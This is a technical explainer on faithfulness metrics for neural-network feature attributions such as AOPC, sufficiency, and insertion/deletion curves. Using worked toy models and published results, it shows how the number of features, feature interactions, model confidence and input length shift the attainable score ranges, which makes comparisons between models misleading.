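# Comparing the faithfulness of explanations across neural networks with different score ranges

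## What does a faithfulness score measure?

A faithfulness score estimates how well an explanation of a neural network's output reflects what the network used to reach it. Faithfulness is sometimes called "fidelity". Researchers use these scores to choose between explanation methods, to find outputs with unfaithful explanations, and to argue that one network is easier to explain than another. Comparing scores between networks is difficult because the best and worst scores that any explanation can get depend on the network and the input. A score of 0.25 may be close to the best possible for one network and poor for another.

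Most of these explanations are attributions. An attribution is a list of numbers giving the contribution of each input feature to the output, where a feature may be a word, a pixel or a patch of an image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the methods that produce attributions. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. LIME perturbs the input at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Grad-CAM, made for image networks, weights the network's internal feature maps by their influence on the chosen class.

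These methods often give conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. Human judgement is a poor way to choose between them, because an explanation can look right and have little to do with the network's computation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) found an example with film reviews in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine its words into one representation, agreed better than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the network's confidence more than deleting those with the highest attention weights.

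### Removing features in order

That deletion is an example of a perturbation, in which the experimenter removes, masks or replaces some features and observes the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used this idea to build a measurement for images. They divided each picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by attribution, and overwrote them with random pixels, most important first, until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture. After each step they recorded how far the network's score for its original answer had fallen. The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If the attribution ranks the squares that matter first, the score falls early and the AOPC is large.

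Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write the quantity for a single input as

AOPC(f, x, r) = (1/N) × Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ [ f(x) − f(x with r₁, …, rᵢ removed) ]

where f is the network's output, x is an input with N features, and r is an order in which to remove them. The attribution enters only through r. Removing the features from the highest-ranked to the lowest gives comprehensiveness, for which higher is better, since losing the important features ought to hurt. Removing them from the lowest-ranked to the highest gives sufficiency, for which lower is better, since losing the unimportant ones ought to change little.

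A three-word sentence is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose a classifier gives "a wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The table below shows invented probabilities for shortened versions.

| Words left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| a wonderful film | 0.90 |
| wonderful film | 0.90 |
| a wonderful | 0.80 |
| a film | 0.50 |
| wonderful | 0.75 |
| film | 0.45 |
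| a | 0.40 |
| (nothing) | 0.30 |

A simple attribution method scores each word by how much the output drops when only that word is removed: 0.40 for "wonderful", 0.10 for "film" and 0 for "a". For comprehensiveness, the words are removed cumulatively from highest score to lowest. The output falls to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, so the drops from the original output are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.50. For sufficiency, the words are removed in reverse order, and the drops are 0, 0.15 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.25. The last drop is 0.60 in both cases because every order ends with an empty sentence.

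Three words can be ordered in six ways, and the AOPCs of these orderings range from 0.25 to 0.50. The attribution therefore has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency possible for this classifier and sentence, but a reader could not tell this from the score of 0.50 alone.

Papers also differ in how they compute the average. Samek and colleagues count the untouched input as a step with a drop of zero, which would turn 0.50 into 0.375 (1.50 divided by 4). DeYoung and colleagues remove only the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, and they define sufficiency by keeping the top words rather than removing the bottom ones. The two definitions agree over a full sequence of steps, since keeping the top two words of three is the same as removing the bottom one. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) replaces probabilities with their logarithms.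 This change alone raises comprehensiveness on the toy sentence from 0.50 to 0.83 and makes scores above 1 possible.

Papers differ on whether higher or lower sufficiency is better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, set negative drops to zero and subtract the result from 1, so higher is better. Keeping only "wonderful" lowers the classifier's output by 0.15, so they would report a sufficiency of 0.85. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also reverses the sign. A score of 0.85 is therefore good by Carton, Rathore and Tan's definition but bad in a paper that reports the drop itself.

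### Curves and correlations

For images, many researchers report the area under the curve instead of the area over it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) define two such scores in *RISE*. To compute the deletion score, they set pixels to a constant value, starting with the most important, and measure the area under the class probability curve. A small area is good. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the most important pixels first, so a large area is good. They chose blur for insertion because a shape on a blank canvas can mislead a classifier, which may mistake an oval patch for a balloon.

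Deletion averages the probability that remains as features are removed, while AOPC averages the probability lost. In the toy sentence, the mean remaining probability over the three steps is 0.40, which is the original 0.90 minus the AOPC of 0.50. Definitions of deletion also vary. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines a deletion curve that removes the least important features first and records the loss of similarity to the original output, so it is related to sufficiency. The paper shows that, under this definition, the insertion and deletion areas add up to exactly 1 if both use the same kind of masking. Most evaluations use blur for one and zeros for the other, so the two areas provide separate information.

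Another type of metric uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) draw random subsets of features, all of the same size, and set each subset to a baseline value. They then compute the faithfulness correlation, which is the correlation between the summed attributions of each subset and the resulting change in output. For the three pairs of words in "a wonderful film", the summed attributions are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the drops in output are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.15, and the correlation is 0.99. Real inputs have far too many subsets to try them all, so the score is estimated from a sample.

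### The parts of a metric

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that all these scores have the same three parts: a comparison (which altered inputs to compare with the original), an assessment (what to compute from the two outputs) and an aggregation rule (how to combine the results). They rebuild eight metrics in this form. Their scheme covers tests that leave the network fixed, but not those that retrain it.

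| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | Input without its top-ranked features, at several depths | Drop in output | Mean |
| Sufficiency of a highlighted set | Input reduced to that set | Drop in output, sign reversed | Single value |
| Insertion | Blurred input with top-ranked features restored | The output itself | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Input with a random subset at baseline | Drop in output, paired with summed attributions | Correlation |
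| Infidelity | Randomly perturbed input | Squared gap between predicted and observed change, sign reversed | Mean |

The choices matter even when the network and input stay the same. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20, in which removing each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of zero, the best possible. But judged by its top two features, it has a comprehensiveness of 14 and a sufficiency of 19, both worse than those of the attributions (2, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 4, 3). The first of these has the best sufficiency of the three (13) and the second has the best comprehensiveness (19), so each attribution is best on a different metric. Shanklin and colleagues interpret the metrics as tests of different claims that one might take an explanation to make, and say that users must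 justify their choice of metric by the explanation's purpose.

They accept a rebuilt metric as equivalent to the original if the two differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, which may depend on the network and the input but not on the explanation. This guarantees only that both metrics rank explanations the same way for one network and one input. They may still disagree when comparing explanations across networks.

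AOPC and deletion, measured as mean remaining output, can rank explanations differently across two classifiers, though never within one. The toy classifier has an AOPC of 0.50 and a deletion score of 0.40. A second classifier that starts at 0.60 on the same sentence and averages 0.25 after removals would have an AOPC of 0.35 and a deletion score of 0.25. The first classifier's explanation would then be better by AOPC but worse by deletion.

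### Which comparisons need a common scale

Two explanation methods can be compared on the same network and input without rescaling their scores. Both scores have the same possible range, so the higher one is better by that metric. Averages over many inputs are less reliable because the range can differ between inputs. If one method scores 0.01 higher on nine inputs and 0.20 lower on the tenth, its average is lower, but this may be only because the tenth input had a wider range of possible scores.

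Comparing one explanation method across two networks requires a common scale, as Petsiuk and colleagues' results for the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16 show.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
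| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

The four methods rank in the same order in every column, whichever metric or network is used. The two metrics, however, rank the networks in opposite orders. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect of the better classifier, but this is true only for insertion. On deletion, every method scores better on VGG16. A network that simply gave lower probabilities to altered images would have smaller areas under both curves, which would produce this pattern whether or not its explanations were any better.

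Carton and colleagues encountered the same problem even when they held the explanation constant. They scored words that human annotators had highlighted, and on five of six datasets those words had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. The raw score cannot show whether RoBERTa relies on other words or its outputs just change more when most of a text is removed.

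Such comparisons are still common. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models. Samek and colleagues, who introduced AOPC, already tracked it over the training of one network and suggested it as a sign of the network's quality, "at least for classifiers that were based on the same network topology". Even that restriction may be too weak, because training can change a network's confidence as well as the features it relies on.

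Comparing one method's scores on two inputs also requires a common scale, even though the network is the same. When outputs are probabilities, the AOPC cannot exceed the output on the full input. A review classified as positive with probability 0.55 can score at most 0.55, while the limit for one classified with probability 0.99 is 0.99. Sorting inputs by raw score to find the badly explained ones therefore partly sorts them by the classifier's confidence.

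### Rescaling the map or the score

Many benchmarks report a normalization step, usually for the attributions. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods on two families of image networks, takes the absolute value of every attribution and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before computing any metric. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) normalizes maps image by image, because some metrics have thresholds or noise levels that depend on a map's scale. However, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the largest value in a map is an unstable statistic, so dividing by it adds variance to comparisons between maps.

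Rescaling an attribution map does not change its AOPC. If the attributions for "a wonderful film" are multiplied by ten, the words are removed in the same order and comprehensiveness stays at 0.50. Faithfulness correlation is also unchanged, since its subsets all have the same size. Infidelity does change, and doubling the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) in the four-feature example raises it from a perfect 0 to 39.5. Taking absolute values can also change AOPC, because a word that counts strongly against the predicted class then moves to the front of the removal order, and removing it raises the output.

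All of this puts attributions from different methods into the same units, but it doesn't change the network's outputs, so the lowest and highest possible AOPC stay the same. The score itself must be corrected before a 0.25 from one network can be compared with a 0.25 from another.

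## Why do two perfectly explained models get different scores?

The lowest and highest AOPC an explanation can get depend on how the model turns its features into an output. Small models show this best because a reader can see the correct attribution in their formulas and check the orderings by hand. In the examples below, well-explained models get different scores because they differ in how many features they use, how those features interact, how confident their outputs are and how long their inputs are.

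### Number of features used

Edin and colleagues compare two linear models with four features, x₁ to x₄. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when removed, and each model outputs a weighted sum of the features. One model spreads its weights over all four features (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4), while the other puts most of its weight on x₃ (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Both output 1 when all the features are present. Removing a feature always lowers the output by that feature's weight, so the weights are the correct attribution.

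The table gives the total drop in output after each removal, using these correct attributions.

| Model and removal order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, most important first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Concentrated, most important first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Spread, least important first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Concentrated, least important first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

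The concentrated model scores better on both comprehensiveness (0.90 against 0.75) and sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50), although neither attribution contains any error. The scores differ because they are cumulative averages. A weight removed at the first step counts in all four drops, one removed at the second step counts in three, and so on, so a model with one very large weight gains the most.

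For a linear model with four features whose output falls from 1 to 0, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always add up to 1.25. The two scores move further apart as the weight is concentrated in fewer features. With four equal weights, every ordering gets 0.625, so a correct ranking has the same AOPC as a random one. If a single feature has all the weight, the correct attribution gets a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.25.

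A worse explanation would also lower comprehensiveness and raise sufficiency, so the spread model looks badly explained. A wrong explanation of the concentrated model can even score higher than the correct explanation of the spread model. If an attribution method wrongly ranks x₄ above x₃ in the concentrated model, the drops are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and comprehensiveness is 0.775, still above the spread model's 0.75.

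Edin and colleagues point out that two models with the same architecture can differ in this way because of their training strategy, their data or chance. They accept that relying on few features may be desirable, but they want researchers to measure it separately, using entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give a suitable definition, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the absolute value of a feature's attribution divided by the sum of the absolute values for all features. The entropy is 0 when one feature has the whole attribution and 1.39 when four features have equal shares. It is 1.28 for the spread model and 0.80 for the concentrated one. Because it is calculated from the attribution, it describes the model only if the attribution is right.

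### Interactions between features

Features in a linear model contribute independently. Edin and colleagues also construct two models in which they do not:

OR model: 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

AND model: 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

A bracket equals 1 in the OR model if at least one of its features is present, and in the AND model only if both are. Both models output 1 on the full input and 0 on the empty one. Four features have 24 possible orderings, and Edin and colleagues searched all of them for the highest and lowest AOPC. The orderings below produce those values.

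| Model | Limit | Removal order | Drops | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Highest | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.600 |
| OR | Lowest | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| AND | Highest | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |
| AND | Lowest | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.650 |

In the OR model, the first removal never has any effect, because the other feature in the pair is still there, whereas in the AND model it destroys a whole pair. Even the worst possible explanation of the AND model has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is better than the OR model's best possible score of 0.60. On sufficiency, where lower is better, every explanation of the OR model scores better than every explanation of the AND model.

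The two models also get different scores under SHAP, a real attribution method, so the difference does not depend on searching over orderings to find the limits. SHAP gives interchangeable features equal credit, and it assigns the same attribution, (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15), to both models. Removing features from highest to lowest attribution gives a comprehensiveness of 0.60 for the OR model and 0.85 for the AND model. The reverse order gives sufficiencies of 0.40 and 0.65. The models' scores therefore differ by 0.25 on each metric.

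Interactions also make it unclear what a perfect explanation is. In a linear model, the correct ranking has both the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency, but no ranking has both in the OR model. The best comprehensiveness requires ranking x₁ and x₂ in the top two places, so that their pair stops contributing as early as possible. The best sufficiency requires one feature from each pair in the top two, so that both pairs keep contributing as long as possible. A ranking with the best sufficiency, 0.325, has a comprehensiveness of at most 0.425.

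Edin and colleagues expect interactions to cause problems for other metrics too, including sensitivity-n, which tests whether the attributions of a group of features add up to the drop in output when the whole group is removed. For a model that computes "x₁ or x₂", removing either feature alone changes nothing, so both attributions should be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two attributions should also add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

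Natural text often contains redundant cues, like the inputs to the OR model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. One of them read a note about a patient with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech" and gave a 0.987 probability that the patient needed immediate care. Deleting any single word changed this probability by less than 0.01. Deleting "minutes" lowered it most, followed by "droop" and then the irrelevant word "glasses". The changes were small partly because each sign of a stroke can stand in for the others, and partly because probabilities near 1 change little even when the model loses a lot of evidence.

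### Confidence

The effect of confidence is easiest to see in a model with additive evidence. In this example, three features carry 2, 1 and 1 units of evidence for a class. The model adds up the evidence from the remaining features, multiplies the sum by a constant t to get z, and converts z to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A larger t makes the model more confident, but the correct attribution ranks the feature with 2 units first whatever the value of t.

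| Evidence left | Output, t = 1 | Drop, t = 1 | Output, t = 0.25 | Drop, t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | – | 0.731 | – |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.622 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.251 | 0.562 | 0.169 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| Mean drop (AOPC) | | 0.28 | | 0.17 |

The two models use the same features in the same proportions. They choose the same class for every combination of features, since both output more than 0.5 if any evidence remains and exactly 0.5 if none does. But the same correct ordering scores 0.28 on one model and 0.17 on the other.

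Changing t is equivalent to temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw class scores, or logits, by a number T before converting them to probabilities, so t = 0.25 corresponds to T = 4. Practitioners choose T on held-out data. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) points out that the predicted class stays the same for every positive T, and concludes that recalibration does not change the behaviour one wants to explain.

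*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) argues that deletion scores are unsuitable for comparing attribution methods on different models, because they depend directly on the model's output and can change with its calibration alone. The three-feature example confirms this in the simplest case, since only the confidence changes. AOPC correctly measures the smaller drop in the less confident model's output, but the size of that drop doesn't show whether the explanation ranks the features correctly.

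However, a more confident model does not always score higher. The next table adds a third model with t = 4. Its comprehensiveness is again the highest AOPC of any ordering, and its sufficiency is again the lowest.

| t | Output on full input | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.170 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.278 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.167 |

At t = 4, comprehensiveness is back to 0.17 because the output has saturated. The first step removes half the model's evidence, but the model's probability stays above 0.999. Delaunay gives a similar example in log-odds, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities. A fall from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, whereas an equal fall from 1.7 to 0 would lower it from 0.85 to 0.50. Saturation also shrinks the range of attainable scores. At t = 4, the correct ordering and its reverse differ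 by only 0.006.

To work around differing score ranges, Böhle and colleagues evaluated only the 250 images that the model classified correctly with the most confidence, according to Hesse and colleagues, who object that these images may not represent the rest. The example also suggests that choosing confident predictions does not put two models on the same scale. The models with t = 1 and t = 4 both start with a probability above 0.98, yet their scores are 0.28 and 0.17.

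Lowering confidence here, by going from t = 1 to t = 0.25, reduces both scores. This makes comprehensiveness worse and sufficiency better, though the attribution is the same. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, suspect a similar effect in real language models. They removed attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different words, and often found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency both fell. They suggest that lower average confidence partly explains this, and note that small shifts in the logits can change confidence without changing any prediction.

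One of their results fits this account well. Removing a single layer from Mistral 7B raised its accuracy on film-review sentences from 0.69 to 0.79. The comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell from 0.110 to 0.049, and their sufficiency fell from 0.126 to 0.029. The explanations became less than half as good by comprehensiveness but improved by sufficiency, for which lower scores are better.

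Lower confidence does not explain another of their results well. Removing one layer from Llama-3 8B left its accuracy on a set of yes/no questions at 0.82, but both scores got worse: comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088, and sufficiency rose from 0.127 to 0.349. In the three-feature example, changing t from one of its three values to another always moves both scores in the same direction. The Llama result looks more like a change in the number of features the model uses, or a real decline in the quality of LIME's explanations, but we cannot tell which from the two scores.

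Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, varied the temperature directly. They explained two image classifiers with Meaningful Perturbation, which looks for the smallest mask that lowers the class probability the most, and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Before measuring the area, they divided each curve by the model's output on the full image, because uncalibrated models are more confident. The area was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the classifier, and they conclude that calibration makes the explanations more faithful.

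That correction does not fully remove the effect of confidence. In the three-feature example, the mean remaining probability divided by the full output is 0.77, 0.72 and 0.83 for t = 0.25, 1 and 4. The lowest value is again in the middle, although the explanation never changed. A dip at a moderate temperature is therefore weak evidence of better explanations. Scafarto and colleagues have some evidence against confidence being the cause, since random explanations produced similar curves before and after calibration. But they recomputed the explanations for each version of a model, so the explanation and the output scale changed together.

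Measuring outputs in log-odds avoids saturation. Shanklin and colleagues note that a metric depends on the model only through a numerical score, which can be a probability or a logit. In log-odds, the drops in the three-feature example are 2t, 3t and 4t, so their mean is 3t. The three models score 0.75, 3 and 12, so the more confident model always scores higher and the gap between models is much larger than before.

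Delaunay reports comprehensiveness in both probabilities and log-odds for seven language models, using the same 100 inputs and a sampling-based form of SHAP. In probabilities, it ranges from 0.483 to 0.602, a factor of 1.25. In log-odds, it ranges from 2.94 to 6.22, a factor of 2.1. The model d1-3B scores higher than Laya-421M in probabilities (0.521 against 0.507) but lower in log-odds (3.35 against 3.82). The choice of output scale can therefore decide which of two models appears better explained. The comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence, because these models differ in much more than that.

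### Input length

Edin and colleagues found that correcting for the attainable range changed their results more on short texts than on long ones. Their hypothesis is that a model reading a long text probably relies on a small part of it, so most removals have no effect. When the important words are removed first, the output falls early and the drop stays at its maximum while the irrelevant words are removed. When the irrelevant words are removed first, the drop stays at zero for most of the sequence. The removals that have no effect therefore push comprehensiveness towards 1 and sufficiency towards 0 for every model, which makes differences between models harder to see.

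We can test the arithmetic on the four toy models. Suppose each input has 36 more features that the models ignore, for a total of 40.

| Model | Attainable range, 4 features | Attainable range, 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.500–0.750 | 0.050–0.975 |
| Concentrated | 0.350–0.900 | 0.035–0.990 |
| OR | 0.325–0.600 | 0.033–0.960 |
| AND | 0.650–0.925 | 0.065–0.993 |

The upper limit for the spread model is now (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 37 × 1.0)/40 = 0.975, and its gap to the concentrated model has shrunk from 0.15 to 0.015. The ranges of the OR and AND models, which did not overlap before, are now almost the same. The hypothesis therefore works for differences in the number of features and in their interactions, provided that the extra features have no effect on the output.

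Adding ignored features does not bring together the scores of models that differ in confidence. With 27 ignored features added to the three-feature example, comprehensiveness rises to 0.46 at t = 1 and 0.22 at t = 0.25, so the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.24. Each extra step adds the full drop in output from the original input to the empty one, which is 0.48 for the more confident model (t = 1) and 0.23 for the other. The upper limits of the four toy models converge because their outputs all fall from 1 to 0. On long texts, the difference between two models' comprehensiveness may therefore mostly reflect how far their outputs can fall.

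The number of removal steps also affects the gap between the two models' scores. With 40 features, the five cut-offs that DeYoung and colleagues use remove 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20 of them. The correct attributions then get 0.82 on the spread model and 0.92 on the concentrated one, a gap of 0.10, compared with 0.015 when the metric includes every step. With 400 features, the smallest step removes all four useful features, so both models score 1. The effect of length therefore depends on the version of the metric as well as on the text.

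### From scores to the quality of explanations

As the examples show, equally good explanations can get different raw scores. The linear models and the three-feature models have correct attributions, but their scores differ. Explanations of different quality can also get the same score. Suppose an attribution for the concentrated model ranks the features x₄, x₃, x₁, x₂. This ranking is wrong because it puts x₄ above the much more important x₃ and the useless x₁ above x₂. The drops are 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.75, the same as for the correct attribution for the spread model.

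A proof by example shows only that such gaps can arise, not how large they are in trained networks, where several causes act at once and nobody knows the correct attribution.

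## How much do score ranges vary in trained models?

Researchers can find the range of scores attainable on a trained network by trying every feature ordering, even without knowing the correct attribution. Edin and colleagues did this for language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. They used only texts with up to 12 features, because the number of orderings rises from 120 for five words to 479 million for twelve. Their sample had 339 Yelp reviews with a median length of 5 words and 66 sentences from the film-review dataset SST-2 with a median of 8. They removed words by replacing them with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word.

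The models were public versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of similar design, fine-tuned on reviews from Yelp, IMDB or SST-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for the RoBERTa trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for the BERT trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 on a typical review is therefore near the limit for that RoBERTa but less than a third of the limit for that BERT. The limits also differed clearly between models on the SST-2 sentences.

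The BERT model's upper limit of 0.8 means that the most damaging order leaves an average probability of at most 0.2, since a probability cannot exceed 1. The model must then switch to the opposite class early in the sequence. With the RoBERTa model's upper limit of 0.3, a nearly certain prediction keeps an average probability of about 0.7 even under the most damaging order, so this model probably often keeps its answer after losing most of the words.

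Each model's limits also vary from review to review. Part of this spread would arise in any two-class model. Suppose a model is almost certain about every full review and gives a completely masked one a 0.9 probability of being positive. The last drop in the sequence is then about 0.1 for a positive review and 0.9 for a negative one, even though the model is equally confident about both full reviews.

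This search uses no attribution method, so the quality of explanations cannot cause the gap between 0.3 and 0.8. Sampling noise cannot cause it either, because values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03 over 339 reviews. But the search does not show why the ranges differ, because the two models have different architectures and training data, and IMDB reviews are usually much longer than the test texts. Edin and colleagues recommend correcting for the range even when two models differ only in their random seed, but no two of their twelve models differ only in that way.

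### Correct explanations with different scores

Nobody can try every ordering of the pixels in an image, so the evidence on larger inputs comes from the scores of particular explanations. For one model and one input, such a score can be written as

score = lowest + q × (highest − lowest)

where q is 0 for the worst ordering and 1 for the best. A score of 0.25 means q = 0.75 if the limits are 0.10 and 0.30, but q = 0.21 if they are 0.10 and 0.80. Scores can therefore vary because the limits vary or because the explanations do, and an average over a sample of inputs has sampling noise as well. To separate the first two causes, a researcher can keep the quality of the explanations constant and change the inputs or the model.

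Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to do this with decision trees. They generated 128-by-128-pixel images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and trained a tree to predict a number computed from the counts of the three shapes. At each branching point, the tree compares one pixel with a threshold to choose between two branches, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. The tree uses only the pixels it tests on the way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave each of these pixels an attribution based on impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at a branching point, and gave all other pixels zero.

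Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regarded these explanations as perfect and expected the best possible score on every metric. Across 2,000 test images, the faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79 (standard deviation 0.30). The faithfulness estimate, which correlates attributions with the changes in output when one region at a time is altered, averaged 0.78 (standard deviation 0.29). AOPC, measured on square regions, averaged only 0.22 (standard deviation 0.18). They concluded that the metrics are too unreliable for real use.

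This conclusion does not follow for AOPC. They treat 1 as the perfect score, but the tree's target values never exceed 0.92. For an image with a true value of 0.25, an AOPC of 1 would require the removals to lower the output to −0.75 on average. Without searching for the limits, we can't tell whether an average of 0.22 is close to the upper limit or far below it.

The correlations have a different problem, because attributions can identify which pixels a tree used and still misstate how much each one mattered. For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 if two pixels are both white and 0 otherwise, and is trained on equal numbers of the four possible combinations. It tests the first pixel and, if that is white, the second. The first test reduces the variance of the labels by 0.0625 and the second by 0.125, so impurity gives the second pixel twice the attribution of the first. But when both are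 white, blacking out either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the image also has a third pixel that the tree doesn't use, the attributions are (0.0625, 0.125, 0), the drops in output are (1, 1, 0), and their correlation is 0.87.

The black background adds to the mismatch because a tree often tests a pixel that is already black. Blacking out that pixel changes nothing, even though the tree used it.

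The study shows that scores vary widely between images even when the same procedure produces every explanation. Sampling noise in the averages is small, since a standard deviation of 0.30 over 2,000 images gives a standard error of 0.007. Faithfulness correlation also has noise within each image because it uses random subsets of features. This noise is unlikely to be the main source of the spread, because the faithfulness estimate, which alters one region at a time, varies just as much.

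Miró-Nicolau and colleagues then trained a second tree on images with textured backgrounds and explained it in the same way. The faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 and the faithfulness estimate from 0.78 to 0.49. They attribute the drops to out-of-distribution inputs, because a black patch looks unusual on a textured image. They also write that the results were much worse on all four metrics, but AOPC rose slightly, from 0.22 to 0.23. The size of the gap between two models depends heavily on the metric, even when the explanations come from the same procedure.

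### The same methods on different models

For neural networks, researchers usually have only the scores of approximate methods. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested six attribution methods on six image classifiers. Their own method, ERIG, modifies Integrated Gradients to reduce noise in the attributions. The table gives the average scores of ERIG and Integrated Gradients. The first three networks are convolutional and the last three are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

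| Network | Insertion, Integrated Gradients (higher is better) | Insertion, ERIG | Deletion, Integrated Gradients (lower is better) | Deletion, ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| EfficientNet | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| ViT-Base | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| EVA-02 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

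ERIG beats Integrated Gradients on both metrics in every network, as one would expect if its explanations were better. But for all six methods, every transformer has a larger area under both curves than every convolutional network, so the transformers look better explained by insertion and worse explained by deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues' results for ResNet50 and VGG16 showed the same conflict. The likely cause is again the output scale, because the transformers probably give higher probabilities to altered images.

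Myana and colleagues also plot how the scores vary between images, giving the mean, the middle half and the full range for each method and network. The middle halves for ERIG and its strongest competitor overlap substantially. Myana and colleagues attribute this to the metrics, which use only the ranking of the pixels. But the scores would also overlap if some images allowed much higher scores than others. Suppose one method scores 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 on four images and another scores 0.01 higher on each. The two distributions overlap almost completely, even though the second method scores higher on every image. The differences between methods on the same image would reveal this. Separate distributions for each method cannot show whether scores vary because the images allow different ranges or because the explanations differ in quality.

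Differing score levels also affect averages over networks. Myana and colleagues report that ERIG leads the best competing method by 0.44% on average, over six networks and three metrics. In most of the 18 comparisons, the two scores differ by less than 4%, but on MobileNetV4 ERIG has an insertion score of 0.412 and the best competitor 0.356, a lead of 16%. Without this comparison, the average would be about −0.4%. The same 0.056 gap would be a lead of only 8% on DeiT3, where the best competitor scores 0.73.

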